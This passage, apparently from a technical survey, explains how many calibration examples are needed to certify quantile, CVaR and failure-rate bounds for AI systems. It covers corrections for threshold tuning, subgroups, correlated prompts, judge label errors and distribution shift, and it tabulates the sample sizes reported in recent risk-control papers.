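An inequality that adapts to the variance of the excesses can tighten the bound further, because most excesses are zero and the rest are often well below the maximum. Snell and colleagues used one such inequality, from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, to bound the mean loss in their image-labelling experiment. It gave a guarantee of 0.055, compared with 0.097 for the mean bound described earlier, while the actual mean was 0.048. Some of the difference between the two guarantees may come from how each method allowed for the choice among 500 decision thresholds.

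### Five CVaR bounds on the same images

Snell and colleagues also bounded the 90% CVaR in that experiment, with 500 calibration images and a delta of 5%. The maximum loss was 1.

| Method | Guaranteed 90% CVaR | Actual 90% CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| DKW inequality | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.971 | 0.228 |
| Order statistics at 50 levels | 0.454 | 0.208 |
| Berk–Jones | 0.453 | 0.208 |
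| Truncated Berk–Jones | 0.419 | 0.207 |

The first two methods fail because their margins are about as large as the tail mass. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov method uses a uniform margin, like the DKW inequality. Dividing delta among the 500 thresholds leaves 0.01% for each, which gives a margin of √(ln(10,000)/1,000), or about 0.096. The tail mass is 0.10, so the method treats 96% of the tail as having the maximum loss. Only the remaining 4% depends on the observed losses, and the guarantee is 0.971.

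For the DKW method, Snell and colleagues bounded the quantile at 50 separate levels within the tail and divided delta among those levels as well. This second division was unnecessary because the DKW inequality already covers every level at once. It widened the margin to about 0.115, more than the whole tail, so every threshold received the same vacuous bound of 1. The method therefore had no basis for choosing between thresholds, and the one it selected had an actual CVaR of 0.500, more than twice that of the others.

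Berk–Jones gives a much tighter bound because its margins narrow towards the top of the distribution. The truncated version is tighter still because it ignores the lower order statistics, which don't affect the 90% CVaR, and uses all of delta for the upper ones.

Much of the gap between the guarantee of 0.419 and the actual CVaR of 0.207 is unavoidable in this setup. When delta is divided among 500 thresholds, 500 examples can't rule out that 1.8% of images have the maximum loss. Those images would fill 18% of the tail, and if the rest of the tail averaged 0.207, the CVaR would be about 0.35. A method that divides delta this way therefore can't usually guarantee much less than 0.35. For a single threshold fixed in advance, the same calculation gives about 0.25.

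None of the five CVaR guarantees failed in 1,000 trials, although a delta of 5% allows about 50 failures. Snell and colleagues attribute this partly to dividing delta, which is too cautious when neighbouring thresholds have nearly the same losses. They also note that a distribution-free bound must hold for the worst-case loss distribution, which losses on real images are unlikely to follow.

### Tracking where future losses can fall

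Shi and colleagues' occupancy method bounds the CVaR of a batch of m future losses. The n sorted calibration losses form n + 1 bins, and each future loss falls into one of them. If there are no ties, every pattern of bin counts is equally likely, averaged over calibration sets. The method draws many patterns at random, treats each future loss as equal to the top of its bin, and computes the batch's CVaR for each pattern. The top bin has no calibration loss above it, so every loss in it is set to the maximum loss B. At a delta of 10%, the bound is the value that 90% of the computed CVaRs do not exceed.

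Shi and colleagues used this bound to tune three models so that their 80% CVaR would stay below 0.4 with 90% confidence. The loss was the share of correct labels or tumour pixels that the model missed. Each trial had 200 calibration examples and a test batch of 500. The table gives the average gap between the test CVaR and the 0.4 limit, and how often each tuned model met the limit. The other method in the table, from Chen and colleagues' 2025 paper, relies on a normal approximation.

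| Task | Gap, occupancy | Gap, truncated Berk–Jones | Gap, order statistics | Limit met, occupancy | Limit met, Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyp images | 0.120 | 0.324 | 0.366 | 93.5% | 84.4% |
| MS-COCO photographs | 0.082 | 0.325 | 0.339 | 95.9% | 84.1% |
| Emotions in text | 0.139 | 0.336 | 0.372 | 92.5% | 84.4% |

Berk–Jones and order statistics met the limit in every trial, but the models tuned with them proposed more labels, because a model has to propose more labels to reliably miss few. On the MS-COCO photographs, the model tuned with the occupancy method proposed 3.3 labels per image on average, compared with 6.8 for truncated Berk–Jones and 7.6 for order statistics.

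Chen and colleagues' method takes the sample CVaR, a weighted sum of order statistics, and adds a multiple of its estimated standard error (1.28 for 90% confidence). The resulting bound is much lower because it leaves out the worst-case allowance at B, but it has no guarantee at any fixed sample size. Noise in the test batches probably explains part of its shortfall here.

A sample with no observed losses is a more serious problem for normal approximations than slightly low coverage. These approximations usually estimate the standard error from the spread of the observed losses, which is zero if all the losses are zero. After 1,000 perfect replies, the upper bound on the 99% CVaR would therefore be 0, even though 1,000 perfect replies would not be surprising if the true value were as high as 0.30.

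The occupancy guarantee covers only the CVaR of one future batch, not that of the distribution all future losses follow. If one reply in 1,000 is extremely toxic, about 61% of batches of 500 will contain none. A company that sends a million replies a day would want a guarantee about the distribution, which Shi and colleagues obtain by letting the batch size grow without limit.

The proof also appears to have a gap. It treats all patterns of counts as equally likely once the calibration losses are known, but the supporting theorem shows this only on average over calibration sets. When the largest calibration loss is mild, more future losses than usual will land in the top bin. A bound on a single quantile still holds because it uses the same rank for every calibration set. A CVaR bound also depends on the sizes of the losses, so the average result is not enough. The success rates in the table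 are all above 90%, which suggests the guarantee held in these tasks, but it needs a better proof before anyone relies on it for a certificate.

In the experiments, the tail of each test batch contained 100 losses, and only a few were likely to fall in the top bin. At the 99% level, the tail of a batch of 500 contains five losses. With 200 calibration examples, all five fall in the top bin in 18.5% of patterns. This exceeds the permitted 10%, so the bound equals B however low the calibration losses are.

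With 1,000 calibration examples, the worst case no longer puts the whole tail in the top bin. At a delta of 5%, the bound for the next 500 replies must still allow for two of their five worst losses landing there, so it is 0.40B even if all 1,000 calibration replies are perfect. For the next 10,000, the bound falls to 0.31B, close to the floor of 0.30B for the whole distribution.

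## What raises the requirement: tuning, subgroups, dependence and label errors

The sample sizes so far assume a single finished system, independent examples, correct labels and calibration data that match deployment. Most evaluations break at least one of these assumptions. More examples can often compensate, but not for wrong labels or a sample from the wrong population.

### Tuning on the calibration data

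Suppose the chatbot company adds a filter that blocks replies above a cutoff score. It tries M cutoffs on its calibration set and keeps the one with the best results. The bound at each cutoff has up to a delta probability of being too low, so the probability that at least one is too low can be as high as M × delta. Choosing the cutoff with the lowest bound tends to favor bounds that are too low.

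The Bonferroni correction computes each bound with delta/M instead of delta, which keeps the total probability of error within delta. The minimum number of examples becomes

n ≥ ln(M/delta) / tau

With the 500 thresholds that Snell and colleagues tried, bounding the 99% quantile requires 917 examples instead of 299. Their 500 examples could bound at most the 98.2% quantile. The table gives the number of examples required for other values of M, with delta at 5%.

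| Cutoffs tried (M) | Minimum n, 99% quantile | Highest level with 500 examples | Exceedances allowed, 99% quantile, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 99.4% | 4 |
| 10 | 528 | 98.9% | 2 |
| 100 | 757 | 98.5% | 1 |
| 500 | 917 | 98.2% | 0 |
| 10,000 | 1,215 | 97.6% | no bound |

The minimum grows only with the logarithm of M, so the first few cutoffs raise it the most. Keeping a bound tight requires a larger increase in examples. Trying 500 cutoffs reduces the delta for each from 5% to 0.01%. At large tail counts, this raises the multiplier on the overshoot from 1.645 to 3.72, so keeping the overshoot the same takes about five times as many examples. After 1,000 perfect replies, the same change in delta raises the lowest valid bound on the 99% CVaR from 0.30B to 0.92B. The CVaR bound that Mulumudi and colleagues prove for heavy-tailed losses contains the same logarithm of the number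 of candidates.

Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, measured this effect on hospital monitors. Their system silences alarms for a dangerous heart rhythm when it judges them false, and 71% of these alarms are false. They wanted 95% confidence that at most 5% of silenced alarms were genuine, and they searched 885 combinations of two thresholds. With 1,555 calibration alarms and the correction, they certified a combination in 11 of 15 runs. When they searched only 59 combinations, they succeeded in 14 runs. They project that succeeding in every run with all 885 combinations would require about 4,000 calibration alarms.

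Without the correction, some certificates failed on held-out data. When Syed and Yasaei chose the most permissive threshold whose observed error rate met the 5% limit, the error rate on held-out alarms exceeded the limit in two thirds of runs. When they used an exact bound without the correction, the error rate still exceeded the limit in 3 of 14 runs. An evaluator who suspects this problem in someone else's certificate can ask how many versions the developer tried, or test the chosen version on fresh examples.

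### Tuning without the correction

The company can skip the correction if its losses move in only one direction as the cutoff changes. Suppose a blocked reply has a loss of 0 and a displayed reply's loss is its toxicity score. Raising the cutoff lets more replies through, so no loss can fall, and neither can the true 99% quantile. The company computes an ordinary bound at each cutoff, starting from the lowest, and keeps the last cutoff before a bound misses its target. To choose an unsafe cutoff, it would have to accept the first unsafe one it reaches, which happens with probability at most delta. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) proves this for any loss that moves in one direction.

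This argument does not cover the share of displayed replies that are toxic, which can rise or fall as the cutoff rises because the number of displayed replies also changes. The argument also requires a target fixed in advance. *Data-Adaptive Tradeoffs among Multiple Risks in Distribution-Free Prediction* (2024) considers users who look at the risk at every cutoff and then choose a compromise. These users need a bound that holds at all cutoffs at once, even if the losses move in only one direction as the cutoff rises.

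For other losses, the company can test the cutoffs in a fixed order. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) shows that each test can use the full delta if the company chooses the order without using the calibration data and stops at the first cutoff that fails. Again, a false certificate requires the first unsafe cutoff in the order to pass. The paper also allows several starting points, with delta divided among them instead of among all the cutoffs. With 20 starting points among 500 cutoffs, the minimum for the 99% quantile is 597 examples instead of 917.

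Testing thresholds in a poor order can end the search at the first step. Syed and Yasaei found that this happened in 15 of 18 runs when they searched upward from the strictest threshold, because that threshold silenced no alarms and so gave no evidence about the error rate. For a limit of 5%, the search should start at a threshold that silences at least 59 calibration alarms, since fewer cannot certify that limit.

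*Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares the correction with fixed-order testing for 23 rules that decide which answers to mathematics problems a system should show. To qualify under a limit of 1.5% wrong among shown answers, a rule must show at least 406 answers without an error with the correction, compared with 199 if it is the only rule tested. With one answer kept per problem, the calibration sets had at most about 490 problems and the rules showed roughly 70% to 80% of the answers, so no rule qualified with the correction in any of 300 trials. Testing the rules in an order based on separate data certified a rule in 23 trials. In *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (Sesia and Svetnik, 2025), fixed-order testing selects more cancer patients than bounds that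 hold at every threshold, but fewer than an uncorrected search, which has no guarantee.

The simplest alternative is to tune on one set and certify the finished system on another, using the full delta. If the two sets are the same size, the 99% quantile requires at least 598 examples in total, about as many as the correction requires for 20 cutoffs. A separate set therefore needs fewer examples than the correction when the company tries more than 20 cutoffs, or more than about five at large tail counts. The tuning set can also be smaller than the certification set, since a poor choice of cutoff doesn't invalidate the certificate.

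Syed and Yasaei's results for separate sets look worse than this arithmetic suggests. They certified 11 of 15 runs when they used all the alarms and the correction. After splitting the alarms in half, they certified 1 run with the list of 885 and 8 when they used the first half to choose a shorter list. Their procedure appears to require a candidate to pass the corrected test on the first half and then an ordinary test on the second, although the guarantee needs only the second test.

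### A certificate for each subgroup

A bound on all traffic can hold even if the cases that exceed it are concentrated in one group of users. If a group accounts for a share g of traffic, up to tau/g of its cases can exceed the bound without making the certificate false. For example, if a language is used in 5% of conversations, up to one in five replies in that language can exceed a valid bound on the 99% quantile.

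In Syed and Yasaei's data, about 6% of the evaluated alarms had no usable pulse signal. Among the alarms the system silenced, 7.5% of those without a usable pulse signal were genuine, compared with 2.9% of those with complete signals. The error rate for alarms without a usable pulse signal exceeded the 5% limit in two of three repetitions, although the overall rate met it every time. The same alarms recur across repetitions, so this is weaker evidence than three separate tests would give, but the difference was in the same direction each time.

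Certifying each group separately requires the full minimum of 299 replies from each group. Among 1,000 randomly chosen replies, about 50 will be in a language that makes up 5% of traffic, enough to bound only that language's 94% quantile. Getting 299 replies in that language from random traffic takes about 6,000 replies. If the company can sample each language separately, ten languages take 2,990 replies, which gives 95% confidence in each certificate. For 95% confidence that all ten are true, the company must also divide delta by ten, which raises the requirement to 528 replies per language and 5,280 overall.

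If a group is too small to certify, the company can still check whether exceedances are concentrated in any group, or it can exclude the small group from the system. Syed and Yasaei point out that little would be lost by never silencing alarms that lack a pulse signal, because there are so few of them.

### Repeated and related prompts

The company could collect 1,000 replies cheaply by sampling ten replies to each of 100 prompts. These would provide less information than replies to 1,000 different prompts, because a prompt that provokes one toxic reply is likely to provoke others. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

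design effect = 1 + (m - 1) × rho

Here m is the number of replies per prompt, and rho is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in losses that comes from differences between prompts. The effective sample size is n divided by the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the formula to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling and notes that the average m can reasonably replace m when the number of replies varies by prompt.

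The effective sample size describes the variance of an average, so it is only a rough guide to rare failures. Kaur warns against using it in the Clopper–Pearson formula and recommends models such as the beta-binomial, in which each prompt has its own failure rate. The table compares the two approaches for 100 prompts with ten replies each and no failures, at 95% confidence.

| Correlation (rho) | Design effect | Effective sample size | Upper bound, 3/effective size | Upper bound, beta-binomial |
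|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 0.10 | 1.9 | 526 | 0.57% | 0.43% |
| 0.25 | 3.25 | 308 | 0.98% | 0.62% |
| 0.45 | 5.05 | 198 | 1.5% | 0.93% |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 3.0% | 2.95% |

The rough bound is more cautious here, but both bounds depend on rho. A test without failures gives no information about rho, because identical losses have no variance to divide. A distribution-free guarantee must therefore allow for the case in the last row, where all replies to a prompt are alike and 1,000 replies count as 100. The largest of the 1,000 losses then bounds the 99% quantile with only 63% confidence, compared with over 99.99% if the replies were independent.

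The company can avoid the problem by using one loss per prompt. If it picks one of the ten replies at random, 100 prompts can bound the 97% quantile. If it uses the worst of the ten, the same 100 prompts can support the stronger claim that the bound covers all ten replies for 97% of prompts.

Correlations measured in AI evaluations vary widely. Lee and colleagues had five models answer each problem and found a correlation of 0.45 between errors on the same problem. Counting problems instead of answers made their bounds 1.26 to 2.58 times as high. One rule showed an answer only if three fresh attempts agreed with it, and 3 of the 1,665 answers it showed were wrong. The upper bound on its error rate was 0.47% when they counted answers and 1.20% when they counted the 341 problems those answers came from. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, sampled 20 responses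 to each prompt and measured a correlation of 0.26, which reduced its 2,400 responses to an effective sample size of 407.

Even a tiny correlation within groups matters when the groups are large. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), the median correlation within the 14 subjects of a general knowledge benchmark was only 0.001. This was for differences between two models' scores, which may be less correlated than the scores themselves. With about 859 questions per subject, the design effect is still nearly 1.9. At the study's highest correlation, 0.036, it would be about 32.

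Prompts written from a shared template are related in the same way. Kaur gives the example of 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, which produces a design effect of 3.4. With that design effect, a suite of 520 prompts would have an effective size of about 153. Failures that cluster in a few prompts or templates are a sign of this problem.

The evaluator can't always estimate the correlation from the test. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that benchmarks often take their questions from only 2 to 10 sources. Standard errors that allow for clusters tend to be too small with so few clusters. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several kinds of interval, including Clopper–Pearson, for benchmarks with related questions. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters achieved the stated confidence at every sample size, but it assumes a particular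 form for the variation between clusters.

Repeated sampling is still useful for finding failures that occur only occasionally on a given prompt. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) samples prompts repeatedly for this purpose and treats every response as an independent trial. Broadwater acknowledges that the uncertainty estimates may be too optimistic if responses are correlated. Even independent responses to one prompt reveal the failure rate only on that prompt, not on prompts outside the test.

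### Wrong labels

A rater or automatic judge can make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm marks a sound output as a failure, and a miss marks a failure as sound. If p is the true failure rate,

observed failure rate = p × (1 - miss rate) + (1 - p) × false-alarm rate

Suppose the chatbot never fails but raters mark 0.5% of sound replies as failures. The company will see about five marked failures in 1,000 replies, which gives an upper bound of 1.05%. The 1,000-reply test for a failure rate below 1% allows at most four marked failures, so the chatbot has only a 44% chance of passing. A larger sample brings the bound closer to 0.5% but not below it, so the company could never certify a failure rate of 0.1% with these labels.

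False alarms make a certificate harder to obtain, and missed failures can make it false. If raters overlook 20% of failures, the observed rate is 80% of the true rate, and the company must divide its bound by 0.8. After 1,000 replies with no recorded failures, the upper bound is then 0.37% instead of 0.30%. Certifying a failure rate below 1% takes 373 replies with no recorded failures instead of 299. If raters miss 50% of failures, it takes 598.

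Automatic judges can have much higher error rates than these. Lee and colleagues tested several ways for a language model to check mathematics answers. When a model solved the problem again and compared results, it agreed with 9.0% of wrong answers and disagreed with 19.8% of correct ones. When they asked a model directly whether the answer was correct and used its stated confidence, the check accepted 54.5% of wrong answers and rejected 27.5% of correct ones. They designed these checks to decide which answers to show, but if the second were used to label a calibration set, it would miss more than half of the failures, and the corrected bound would be 2.2 times the uncorrected one. Either check would also produce too many false alarms to allow any certificate at the 99% level.

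*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects the observed rate for both kinds of error. Rearranging the formula above gives

p = (observed rate - false-alarm rate) / (1 - miss rate - false-alarm rate)

The paper gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If 1% of answers are wrong, this judge marks 10.6% as wrong, and the formula turns 10.6% back into 1%. But nearly all of the answers it marks as wrong are false alarms, so a small error in the false-alarm rate causes a large relative error in the estimate. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 10% with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes about 90,000 answers known to be right.

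A remedy for false alarms that takes less work is to have an expert recheck every output that the judge marks as a failure. With 1,000 replies and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the expert would recheck about 100. The expert should not check only the outputs that look like mistakes, because the count would then omit any true failures that the expert wrongly clears.

Misses are harder to find because they are among the outputs marked as sound. The company can test the judge on known failures that resemble those it expects in deployment. If the judge catches all 59 of 59, its miss rate is below 5% with 95% confidence. To combine this result with the main test, the company must divide delta between them. If it allows 2.5% for each, it can bound the miss rate below 6.1% and, after 1,000 clean replies, the failure rate below 0.39%.

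The evaluator must measure these error rates on outputs from the system under test. When a model checked answers by solving the problem again, it accepted 9.0% of wrong answers on Lee and colleagues' main benchmark but 43.5% on a harder one. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge's error rates can depend on the records of agents' actions that it reads, so an evaluator generally can't apply rates measured on one agent to another. It recommends auditing a random sample.

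Asking the same judge to rate an item again adds little information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) collected ten ratings of each item and found correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 between them on one benchmark. By the design-effect formula, the ten ratings were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. The effective number of ratings cannot exceed 1/rho, where rho is the correlation between ratings, however many the evaluator collects.

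### Different cases in deployment

If deployment brings a different mix of cases, the company can weight its calibration losses to match. The weight of each example is its type's share of deployment divided by its type's share of the calibration set. The usual measure of what remains is the weighted effective sample size:

(sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

Suppose the calibration set has 900 English replies and 100 Spanish ones, but the company expects half of its future traffic to be in Spanish. Each English reply gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each Spanish reply a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 2,778, so the effective sample size is 360. The tail count for the worst 1% falls from 10 to 3.6.

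The effective sample size is useful for judging how much the weights reduce precision, but it does not guarantee a bound on the tail. Here it is 360, which is more than the 299 examples needed for the 99% quantile, but all the bad replies could be in Spanish. In that case, slightly more than 2% of Spanish replies could be bad, and there is about a 13% chance that the 100 Spanish examples include none of them, which would make the largest calibration loss a false bound. Adding 50 Spanish replies would reduce that probability to just under 5%. A safer measure of sample size is n divided by the largest weight, which gives 200 here.

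Weights also have to be correct. In Sesia and Svetnik's cancer study, some patients left before follow-up ended, and the analysis gave extra weight to those who remained. Sesia and Svetnik show that if the model used to calculate these weights is wrong, the resulting bias does not shrink as the sample grows. The chatbot company faces the same risk if its forecast of Spanish traffic is wrong.

Weights cannot compensate for a type of case that never appears in the calibration set. Weights based on language also cannot correct for Spanish users starting to ask riskier questions. Before relying on a certificate, the company should compare recent traffic with the calibration set and collect more examples of any type of case that has few or none.

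### Several costs at once

These increases multiply when they occur together. Suppose the company wants to certify a failure rate below 1% separately in English and Spanish, with 95% confidence that both certificates are true. It tries 20 cutoffs on the calibration data, and its raters miss 20% of failures. It must then divide delta by 40 and test for an observed failure rate of 0.8% instead of 1%. This raises the minimum from 299 clean replies to 833 in each language, or 1,666 in total. If it tuned the cutoff on separate data, it would need 460 in each language, or 920 in total, plus the replies used for tuning.

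## What 100 to 10,000 examples can certify

The labeling budget often fixes the number of examples in advance, so the table below lists the strongest claims available at 95% confidence for each number of examples. It assumes that the examples are independent, the labels are correct and, except in the column for 500 thresholds, nobody tuned the system on the calibration data. The formulas come from the earlier sections on the smallest calibration set, zero failures, tighter quantile bounds, CVaR and tuning.

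### The budget table

| Examples (n) | Highest quantile level with any bound | Highest level with four exceedances allowed | Highest level after trying 500 thresholds | Lowest failure rate a clean sheet supports | 95% CVaR floor (share of B) | 99% CVaR floor (share of B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97.0% | 91.1% | 91.2% | 2.95% | 0.590 | vacuous |
| 300 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 0.99% | 0.199 | 0.994 |
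| 500 | 99.4% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 0.60% | 0.119 | 0.597 |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 0.30% | 0.060 | 0.299 |
| 3,000 | 99.90% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 0.10% | 0.020 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 99.97% | 99.91% | 99.91% | 0.03% | 0.006 | 0.030 |

With 100 examples, an evaluator can bound the 95% quantile but not the 99%. If all 100 outputs pass, up to 2.95% of future outputs could fail. Even if every observed loss is zero, the worst 5% of cases could average 0.59 of the maximum loss, and the data put no limit on the average of the worst 1%.

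With 300 examples, it is possible to bound the 99% quantile, but the only valid bound is the highest observed loss. A bound that four of the observed losses exceed is valid only for the 97% quantile. If none of the 300 examples is a failure, the failure rate can be bounded at just under 1%. The 99% CVaR remains almost unbounded.

With 500 examples, the evaluator can make useful claims about the worst 5%, whose CVaR floor falls to 0.12. The floor for the worst 1% is still 0.60.

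With 1,000 examples, the evaluator can bound the 99% quantile with a threshold that up to four losses exceed. After a search over 500 thresholds, however, only the highest observed loss is a valid bound. If none of the examples fails, the evaluator can bound the failure rate at 0.30% and the 99% CVaR at 30% of the maximum possible loss.

With 3,000 examples, only the highest loss can serve as a bound on the 99.9% quantile, as with 300 examples and the 99% quantile. The larger set also lowers the 99% CVaR floor to 0.10. With 10,000 examples, the evaluator can allow four exceedances at the 99.9% level, and observing no failures limits the failure rate to 0.03%.

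The columns for four exceedances and 500 thresholds are almost identical by coincidence. The first requires a tail count of about 9.15 and the second about 9.21. The minimum is 3, so an evaluator who wants either a steadier bound or the freedom to tune should plan for about three times that.

### Calibration sets in recent work

Recent papers on risk control, which adjusts a system until a bound on its losses meets a chosen limit, mostly use a few hundred calibration examples. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) flag possible errors in AI-written medical summaries for clinicians to check. They require 95% confidence that the system misses, on average, at most 15% of the important omissions in a document. They calculate that this guarantee needs at least 19 calibration documents, because 0.85^19 is just below 5%, and they use between 86 and 350.

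*Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a chain of three language models in which each model either answers a question or passes it to a more expensive one. Sun and colleagues certify the three stages on 318, 318 and 384 examples, with a guarantee, which holds only on average, that the chain accepts a wrong answer to at most 45% of questions. This limit is very loose, since the cheapest model alone was wrong on only 25% of test questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark. They report results at 45% because both their method and the main alternative pass at that limit on all three benchmarks, and they note that the guarantee doesn't cover a limit chosen by looking at which certificates pass.

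The other two new entries in the next table are *IntroConformal* (2026) and *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026). The first removes doubtful claims from AI-written descriptions of images. The second tests when a language model can meet an error limit by withholding uncertain answers. The last column gives the highest quantile level that each calibration set could bound at 95% confidence if its examples were independent and came from one finished system.

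| Paper | Task | Calibration examples | Main limit or tail level | Confidence | Highest possible level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Images and text labels | 200 | 80% CVaR, 85% to 95% quantiles | 90% | 98.5% |
| Uddin and colleagues | Replacing a costly model | About 300 | 20% failures | 90% | 99.0% |
| Bedi and colleagues | Medical summaries | 86 to 350 | 15% of omissions missed | 95% | 96.6% to 99.1% |
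| Sun and colleagues | Chains of language models | 318 to 384 per stage | 45% wrong | Average only | 99.1% to 99.2% |
| *IntroConformal* | Image descriptions | 400 | 10% false claims, 17% after correction | 90% | 99.3% |
| Lee and colleagues | Mathematics answers | About 490 | 1.5% wrong | 95% | 99.4% |
| Kotte | Extraction and question answering | 240 to 2,166 | 5% to 40% error | 90% | 98.8% to 99.9% |
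| Syed and Yasaei | Hospital alarms | 1,555 | 5% wrongly silenced | 95% | 99.8% |
| Chen and colleagues | Toxic replies | 6,000 | 50%, 75% and 90% quantile and CVaR | 95% | 99.95% |

Only one of the nine papers, by Lee and colleagues, tries to bound a quantile above 95%, and its calibration sets were too small to do so after the correction for comparing 23 rules. Several of the other papers test limits on the average loss as strict as 5%, which is equivalent to bounding the 95% quantile for pass/fail losses and constrains the tail even less for graded losses.

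Sample size alone doesn't explain these loose limits, since every calibration set in the table could support a higher level than its paper aimed for. Often the model simply makes too many errors. If a model is wrong on a share mu of questions and the limit among the answers it shows is alpha, it must withhold at least

(mu - alpha) / (1 - alpha)

of its answers, even if it can tell exactly which ones are wrong. The models that Kotte tested were wrong on about a third of the humanities questions in MMLU. They would have to withhold at least 26% of their answers to meet a 10% limit and 33% to meet a 1% limit, and more calibration data would not change this. At the stricter limits in Kotte's study, the best of three bounds certified only 80 of 716 configurations.

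Strict limits also leave people more to review. At the 15% limit, Bedi and colleagues' system flagged 29% of the source sentences for clinicians to review in one set of doctor–patient conversations, and 62% to 72% in three sets of longer documents. At a much stricter limit, clinicians would have to read nearly the whole source.

Part of the problem with *IntroConformal* is that it uses Hoeffding's inequality, which adds the same margin to the observed average loss however small the losses are. With 400 examples and 90% confidence, the margin is 5.4 percentage points, so no threshold can meet a 5% limit, even with no observed losses. Correcting for up to 20,000 thresholds raises the margin to 12.4 points. With no observed losses, a bound that narrows as the average loss approaches zero would give 0.6% for one threshold and 3.0% after the same correction.

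In the paper, the share of descriptions from which the filter removed every claim fell sharply as the calibration set grew from 100 to 200 examples. The same margin probably explains this drop. With fewer than 116 calibration examples, the margin exceeds 10 points, so no threshold can meet the 10% limit.

Small subgroups lead researchers to choose guarantees that hold only on average. Paul, Shovo and Lee (2026), in *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control*, mark the parts of a computer-drawn lesion outline that a reviewer should check. They calibrate separately for errors near the outline and errors far from it, each time using only images that contain that kind of error. They chose an average guarantee because high-confidence bounds typically need more such images than they had for the distant errors. On skin images from an outside collection,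 the original thresholds missed too many errors, but recalibrating with 100 of those images brought the average miss rate below the limits. With 100 images, Hoeffding's inequality at 95% confidence would have added a margin of 12 percentage points.

The largest set in the table was feasible because a model supplied the labels. Chen and colleagues generated 40 replies to each of 10,000 prompts and used 60% of the prompts for calibration. Their method requires human ratings of every reply it keeps, up to 32 per prompt, but in this experiment they used an existing toxicity model instead.

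### A request for the 99.9% quantile

Suppose a team has built a tool that drafts letters to patients, and experts have graded 2,000 of its letters from 0 (harmless) to 1 (dangerous). A hospital asks the team to certify the 99.9% quantile with 95% confidence, which takes 2,995 examples. On average, only two of 2,000 letters would come from the worst 0.1%, and there is a 13.5% chance that none do. With 2,000 letters, the highest quantile the team can certify at 95% confidence is the 99.85% quantile.

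Suppose the highest score is 0.82, the second-highest 0.71 and the fifth-highest 0.52. Without an assumption about the shape of the tail, the team has these choices:

| Choice | Bound it reports | What it can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the level to 99.85% | 0.82 | With 95% confidence, at most 0.15% of letters score above 0.82 |
| Lower the level to 99.5% | 0.52 | With 95% confidence, at most 0.5% of letters score above 0.52 |
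| Lower the confidence | 0.82 | With 86% confidence, at most 0.1% of letters score above 0.82 |
| Give an average-only guarantee | 0.71 | Averaged over calibration sets, at most 0.1% of letters score above the second-highest calibration score |
| Grade 995 more letters | The highest of 2,995 scores | With 95% confidence, at most 0.1% of letters score above that value |

The team should choose before it looks at the scores. For a certificate it will issue once, lowering the level to 99.85% is usually the best choice that needs no new labels. The hospital gives up little, since the certificate allows 1,500 letters per million above the bound instead of 1,000. If 0.82 is too high to be useful, the 99.5% level gives a much lower bound but allows 5,000 letters per million above it.

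Lowering the confidence keeps the level the hospital asked for, but the chance of a false certificate rises from 5% to as much as 13.5%. The certificate has to make this clear, because a reader who sees "99.9%" may not notice that the confidence has changed.

A guarantee that holds only on average over calibration sets requires just 999 examples. With 2,000 letters, the team can report the second-highest score as its bound. However, that score falls below the true 99.9% quantile in about 41% of calibration sets, which is too often for a certificate that the hospital will rely on for years.

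Sesia and Svetnik found a similar trade-off when selecting low-risk cancer patients. Their average-only method usually selected more patients, while the high-confidence method gave stronger protection, especially when few patients qualified.

Only grading 995 more letters gives the hospital exactly what it asked for. The team can combine them with the first 2,000 if it extends the sample because of the required sample size and not because of the scores. The bound may get worse, because before anyone sees the scores, there is a one in three chance that the highest of the 2,995 scores will come from a new letter. To allow four exceedances at the 99.9% level, the team would need about 9,150 graded letters in total.

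If the team had already used the 2,000 letters to choose among 500 versions of the tool, its ceiling would be 99.54% instead of 99.85%. If the hospital had asked about the average loss over the worst 0.1% of letters, even 2,000 perfect scores would give no bound. For the worst 1%, they would limit the average loss to 0.15.

### Failures per million uses

A certified failure rate can look smaller than it is when expressed as a percentage. Broadwater argues for multiplying the failure rate per response by the volume of real use to get the expected number of incidents. Multiplying an upper bound on the rate by the same volume gives the largest expected number of failures that the certificate allows.

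| Clean examples | Certified failure rate | Expected failures allowed per million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 29,500 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 9,900 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |

A limit of 3,000 failures per million may be acceptable for awkward phrasing but not for wrong drug doses. Certifying at most one failure per million takes about three million examples with no failures, 500 times as many examples as the largest calibration set in the survey. At one minute per example, labeling them would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person.

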